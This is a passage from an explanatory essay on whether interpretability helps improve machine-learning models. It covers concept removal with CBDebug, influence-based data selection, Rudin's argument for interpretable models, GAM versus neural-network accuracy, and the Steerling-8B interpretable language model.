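| Concepts removed | 61.2% | 13.9% | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% | 92.4% | 72.5% |
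| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% | 93.7% | 79.4% |

Removing concepts without retraining greatly reduced Post-hoc CBM's performance on the worst group, because the model used only about 10 to 30 concepts and had few left. Ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts. For example, after people removed "forest" and "tree", the retrained model used "bamboo" and "green primary color" to recognize land birds.

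CBDebug, the researchers' own method, uses the scores of the removed concepts to identify which images contain the shortcut. It then gives more weight to images in which the shortcut and the label don't go together, much as in the example of the two branches, and mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the other images. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the weights alone did slightly better than the full method, with 55.6% accuracy on the worst group. The full method's results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the six sessions.

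Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the concepts to remove. With CBDebug, accuracy for the worst group in CelebA rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Both figures rose on Waterbirds, so average accuracy often falls, but not always.

These experiments are the best evidence here that knowing which features a model uses can lead to a better model. But the researchers had built the model so that people could read its concepts, and removing concepts helped consistently only when they also changed the training data.

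### Choosing training examples by their influence

Influence estimates can also be used to choose which training examples to drop, because they are estimated to raise the error on a validation set, and which to collect more of, because they are estimated to lower it. Quirke and colleagues showed that such estimates can find training data that affects performance: removing the most influential tokens made a language model worse at biosecurity questions. But they removed useful data on purpose, so their experiment did not test whether removing data that hurts performance improves a model.

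The choice of validation set strongly affects which training examples are identified as harmful. If it contains no houses with a sea view, the estimates will probably identify the expensive sea-view sales in the training set as harmful, because they raise the predicted prices of ordinary houses. Deleting those sales would improve the validation score but make predictions for sea-view houses worse.

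### Improving results without attributions

An agent can also look for groups in which the network does badly. Suppose 75% of the test cases are houses, of which the network gets 95% right, and 25% are flats, of which it gets 55% right. The overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%. Raising accuracy on flats to 75% would bring the total to 90%, whereas perfect predictions for houses would bring it only to 88.75%. The agent should therefore collect more examples of flats, or add a column that matters for flats, such as which floor they are on. This analysis requires only the predictions and the true labels, but it misses groups that nobody thinks to check.

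Trying different settings, such as the learning rate or the number of neurons, requires even less knowledge. The main risk is mistaking luck for improvement. With 1,000 validation cases and an accuracy of 85%, chance moves the measured accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. The best of 20 equally good settings can therefore look about two points better than the average, or less if they all make similar mistakes. Testing the chosen setting on a separate test set shows whether the gain is real.

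Adding more data often helps most. In Tao and Shokri's experiment, going from 50 to 1,500 drawings of foxes and cats raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.1% with labels alone, a larger gain than the marked regions gave at any dataset size. But more data from the same source don't help if all of them contain the same shortcut. When every drawing contained the planted shortcut, accuracy was 62.0% with 50 drawings and 60.1% with 1,000.

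Developers can improve a network without knowing which features shaped its weights, by changing something, training again and keeping what works. But opacity makes the search slower and developers more likely to be misled, especially when the test set has the same fault as the training set.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid this problem by using models people can understand from the start, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few meaningful features. She says an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. She also argues that for many problems, particularly those where the data has meaningful columns, there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

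Rudin's example is COMPAS, the commercial program behind the dataset of the same name. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, yet predicts new arrests no better than three rules about age and past crimes. If people enter 1% of the items incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made significant gains by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and building better features. The most accurate models it found were simple. Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. The project did not include a comparison team that used a black box and examined the data just as carefully, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using interpretable models.

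Other papers compare the accuracy of interpretable models and black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a generalized additive model (GAM). It argues that a black box with good explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. In one, which covered 16 drug research tasks, black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but the difference was limited. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

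The accuracy gap between GAMs and neural networks depends on how the features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when combinations of many features matter, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. In the bicycle workshop, a GAM loses accuracy because it adds separate effects for frames and wheels, while a bicycle needs both. If the workshop has at most one frame and one pair of wheels, the best such sum predicts 0.75 bicycles with both parts, 0.25 with only one and −0.25 with neither, when the correct numbers are 1, 0 and 0.

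Adding a term for each pair of features solves this but makes the model harder to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that these pairwise terms are often too irregular to interpret or check, even though people regard the models as transparent. Koike's simpler version, which gives each pair a single smooth bump, was about as accurate as standard GAMs on six datasets and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairwise terms.

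*XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data interpretable. The network matched ordinary black boxes on some datasets and did slightly worse than the best tree-based models on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very simple models took much longer to train.

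It therefore makes sense for an agent with a table of house sales to train a generalized additive model (GAM) alongside the network. If the two are equally accurate, the agent can use the GAM, since its curves are readable. If the network is much more accurate, it is probably using combinations of features that the GAM leaves out, which is a clue about which columns to combine.

### An interpretable language model

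Rudin's case is strongest for tables. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested whether the approach also works for a large language model. Their Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights, calculates the score of each possible next token as a sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The developers labelled the training text with 33,732 named concepts, the known concepts. The model learned roughly 101,000 unknown concepts without labels. The remainder contains whatever the concepts miss. Known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes concepts that nobody has named.

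Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't separate any performance lost to interpretability from the effect of less training.

Experiments with smaller models are more informative, because Madsen and colleagues trained versions with and without the concept layer on the same data. They describe the resulting drop in performance as a small offset that does not grow with scale. However, the layer made up 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling-8B, which put the small interpretable models at a disadvantage and made their improvement with size look steeper. The trend still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72).

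The researchers kept the remainder because full transparency would have lowered accuracy further. When they removed it from a smaller model, so that every contribution had to pass through a concept, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 31% instead of 36%.

The concepts also let a user strengthen or suppress a topic without retraining. After further training for this purpose, the model's text expressed the chosen concept more strongly, and its average rating rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The test measured whether the concept appeared and whether the text read well, not whether the model's answers became more accurate.

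The repairs made by Steerling-8B's developers are a useful test of whether improving a model depends on interpretability. Halfway through training, the model began to do worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It was being trained to fill in hidden tokens, and the developers noticed that the decline began when the training schedule reached the point of hiding about half of them. They trained two copies further from the same checkpoint. The copy trained with mostly high shares of hidden tokens scored 28.0% on MMLU, and the copy trained with evenly varied shares scored 41.6%.

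After weak results in maths and programming, Steerling-8B's developers checked the training data and found that only slightly more than 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion tokens were maths or code. They compared four new mixtures in short training runs and chose the only one that improved every benchmark. After longer training with this mixture and other changes, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 32.1% to 42.4%, and the score on a set of school maths problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. Steerling-8B can attribute its outputs to input tokens, concepts and training data, but the developers used benchmark scores, a count of the training data and comparisons between training runs to find and fix these two faults.
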